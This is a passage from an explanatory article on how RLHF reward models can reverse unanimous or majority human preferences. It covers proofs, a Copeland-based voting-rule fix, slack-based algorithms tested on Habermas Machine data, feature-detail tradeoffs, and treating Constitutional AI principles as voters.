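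The proof relies on symmetry. When comparisons are evenly spread, a voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter's own vector, and the loss falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose θ ranks some pair against everyone's preference. Then every voter's vector lies on one side of a line through the origin, and θ lies on the other. Training could turn θ towards the voters' side, without changing its length, so that its angle to every voter's vector shrinks and everyone's loss falls. So the best θ never reverses a unanimous preference.

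Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail even with evenly spread directions if the comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Equal lengths are easier to arrange than evenly spread directions, because a developer can rescale every difference vector to length one before computing the loss. In the single-voter example, rescaling all three differences moves the best vector of length one from (1.00, 0.004) to about (0.68, 0.73), which ranks c just above b.

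Even coverage is much harder to achieve, because a language model's features can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a chatbot's answers are unlikely to spread evenly over them. A developer could give extra weight to comparisons in rare directions, or collect more of them, but that also changes how much different preferences count. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even under the ideal conditions. This failure is less worrying, because with two opposed groups of voters, consistency would force θ to jump from one group's vector to the other's when the larger group drops below half, and many people would prefer a gradual compromise.

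### Replacing the loss with a voting rule

Ge and colleagues' own fix is a rule that does not minimise a loss, called *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (Pareto optimality). An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats by a majority. The rule first requires the final ranking to respect every unanimous preference. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the highest Copeland score that some reward vector could put in that place, given the choices already made.

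In the six-answer example, two of the three voters share a ranking, so the majority agrees with it on every pair. The Copeland scores are 5 for a, then 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 down the table. The vector (1, 3) produces this order, so the rule returns that order, which places c′ above c.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if most voters rank it first, and moving the winning answer up in a voter's ranking never makes it lose. The explicit Pareto requirement is necessary because, as they also prove, any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority sometimes reverses a unanimous preference. Voting rules that don't have to be linear can avoid this problem, and the ordinary Copeland rule satisfies the Pareto principle.

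The rule is fast enough for a modest number of answers, since the number of small optimisation problems it solves grows with the square of the number of answers. A bigger obstacle is that the developer must know which preferences are unanimous and which answer in each pair the majority prefers. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples, or predicting each rater's full ranking from a few choices. But a sample can't establish that a preference is unanimous in a large population, only that exceptions are rare. The guarantee also covers only the answers that raters ranked, while a chatbot will mostly produce new ones.

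### Counting reversals in real rankings

The repair also assumes that every voter's ranking comes from some reward vector, which may not be true of real rankings. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in increasing or decreasing order, so it cannot put the middle answer first. If all the voters put that answer first, no linear rule can match their preference, and leximax Copeland has no ranking to return.

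Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, deal with this by letting each answer depart from the linear model. The reward of answer c becomes

r(c) = θ · x_c + ε_c

where ε_c is a correction for that answer alone, called slack. In the example, with θ = 1, a slack of 1.001 for the middle answer lifts its reward to 2.001, just above the third answer's 2. The algorithm requires the winner of every unanimous or majority preference to score higher by at least a small margin, after dropping enough majority preferences to remove any cycles. It never drops a unanimous one. It then minimises the total slack, with each entry of θ between −1 and 1.

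Slack doesn't help with new answers, so a developer can only deploy θ. A second version of the algorithm therefore also penalises θ for each preference that θ alone fails to satisfy by the required margin. In simulations with 11 voters, 50 answers and 25 features, this version reversed the fewest preferences. Its advantage over the linear Bradley–Terry model grew as the voters disagreed more.

Nasipuri and colleagues also tested the methods on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people ranked four such statements on one topic. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 elections, containing 2,000 statements, and used a standard text encoder to produce 768 features for each statement. They then counted how many preferences θ reversed without any slack.

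| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Least slack, with a penalty on θ | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The Bradley–Terry model reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, so the failure also occurs outside artificial examples. But the rate is hard to apply elsewhere, for two reasons. First, Nasipuri and colleagues kept each entry of this model's θ between −1 and 1, and a limit on θ causes the reversals in the single-voter example. Second, they counted reversals among the preferences they had used for fitting. The results therefore don't show which method would do best on new statements, and overfitting may explain part of the success of a method that fits 768 numbers to 2,000 statements.

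The advantage on unanimous preferences also depended on the number of features. Nasipuri and colleagues repeated the test with between 25 and 500 features, using 100 or 500 elections. The penalised method reversed fewer preferences overall in every run, but the Bradley–Terry model reversed fewer unanimous ones in five of the eight. With 500 features, for example, it reversed 3.34% of them, compared with 5.07% for the penalised method. One likely reason is that the penalty is the same whether all five people share a preference or only three do, while in the Bradley–Terry loss a five-to-none vote has much more influence than a three-to-two vote. A developer who cares most about unanimity could keep the algorithm but increase the penalty for reversing unanimous preferences.

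### More features and more cycles

In these tests, reversals became less common as the number of features rose. Dong and colleagues, whose experiments on intermediate levels of detail came up earlier, explain why more features do not always improve the fit. They compare a reward model's loss with that of an ideal predictor, which knows exactly what share of raters prefers each answer in every pair. The excess splits exactly into two parts:

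excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from answers that the features cannot distinguish. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single set of rewards can fit, such as those in a cycle. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound for each. As the features become more detailed, the bound on the embedding loss falls or stays the same, while the bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same.

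Suppose three answers form a majority cycle, with two-thirds of raters on the winning side of each pair. If the features separate all three answers, the best fit gives them equal rewards. The model then predicts 50% for every pair instead of 67%, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. If the features can't distinguish two of the answers, the average preference between those two and the third is 50%, which equal rewards fit perfectly. The excess loss is still 0.057, but it is now all embedding loss, because merging the two answers hides the cycle and makes the preferences look consistent.

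Hiding a unanimous preference produces an excess loss of 0.69 on that pair, about twelve times the excess loss on each pair in the cycle. So a developer who reduces the number of features should check whether raters agree about the answers that become indistinguishable.

Dong and colleagues find the same trade-off in direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also show that training the features and the rewards together does not guarantee the best balance. These results concern how closely rewards fit the whole pool of preferences, and don't predict how often a model will reverse a preference that everyone shares.

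### What is known about deployed models

None of these four papers tests the reward model of a deployed chatbot. Their evidence consists of worst-case theorems and experiments with simple models on fixed features. Deployed reward models may do better, because developers often also train the underlying language model, which can create features that separate answers raters care about. They may also do worse, because they must score answers unlike any in the training data, and none of the guarantees for unrestricted rewards applies to those answers. Developers often stop training early or penalise large parameters to avoid overfitting, and either can keep reward gaps small, much as the limit on the length of θ does.

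A developer could measure the problem directly by collecting pairs of new answers that a panel of raters all rank the same way, and counting how often the reward model reverses their ranking. Ordinary training data may not allow this, since a dataset with one rater per comparison doesn't show which preferences people share. The test should include pairs that differ in a small but important detail, because the theorems suggest that reversals are most likely on such pairs.

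### Written principles as voters

How often reversals could occur also depends on how often the voters agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto principle matters most when the voters are written principles instead of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a list of principles guides the comparisons between answers. One can treat each principle as a voter, with helpfulness voting for the more helpful answer and harmlessness for the less harmful one. A reversal then means that the reward model gives a higher score to an answer that is worse by every principle on the list.

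Hollender and Kraiczy argue that a few principles will all agree more often than many raters will. They state this in a footnote without measuring it, but the arithmetic supports it if the voters are independent. If each voter has an 80% chance of preferring the better answer, three voters all prefer it 51% of the time and five voters 33%. With 100 voters, the chance is about two in ten billion.

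However, raters often prefer an answer for the same reasons, so their choices are not independent. Nearly everyone prefers a correct sum to an incorrect one, no matter how many people a developer asks. The percentages in the Habermas Machine test imply that all five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs that Nasipuri and colleagues counted, compared with about 6% if everyone had chosen at random. The statements in that test were also on topics for group deliberation, where one would expect less agreement than on questions of fact.

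Developers include both helpfulness and harmlessness as principles because the two can conflict, and a principle that always matched the others would add nothing to the list. Unanimity is also less likely when the list is long. Many principles won't distinguish between two answers. If both are honest, for example, the principle of honesty favors neither. Strict unanimity among principles could therefore be rare even when one answer is clearly better, and a developer would then need strong Pareto. The theorems on reward models assume that every voter strictly prefers one answer in each pair, so they don't directly cover cases where some principles favor neither.

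The case for respecting unanimity is also different when the voters are principles. A reward model that overrides a preference shared by all the stakeholders goes against the people it is supposed to serve, whereas principles have no welfare to lose. If the list of principles contains everything that matters, it is still a mistake to score an answer higher when it is worse by every principle, because there is no other reason to favour it. If the list is incomplete, the answer might be better for a reason that nobody wrote down. One answer could also be better by every principle while every user prefers the other, and a reward model that respected the principles perfectly would then produce a unanimity reversal among the users.
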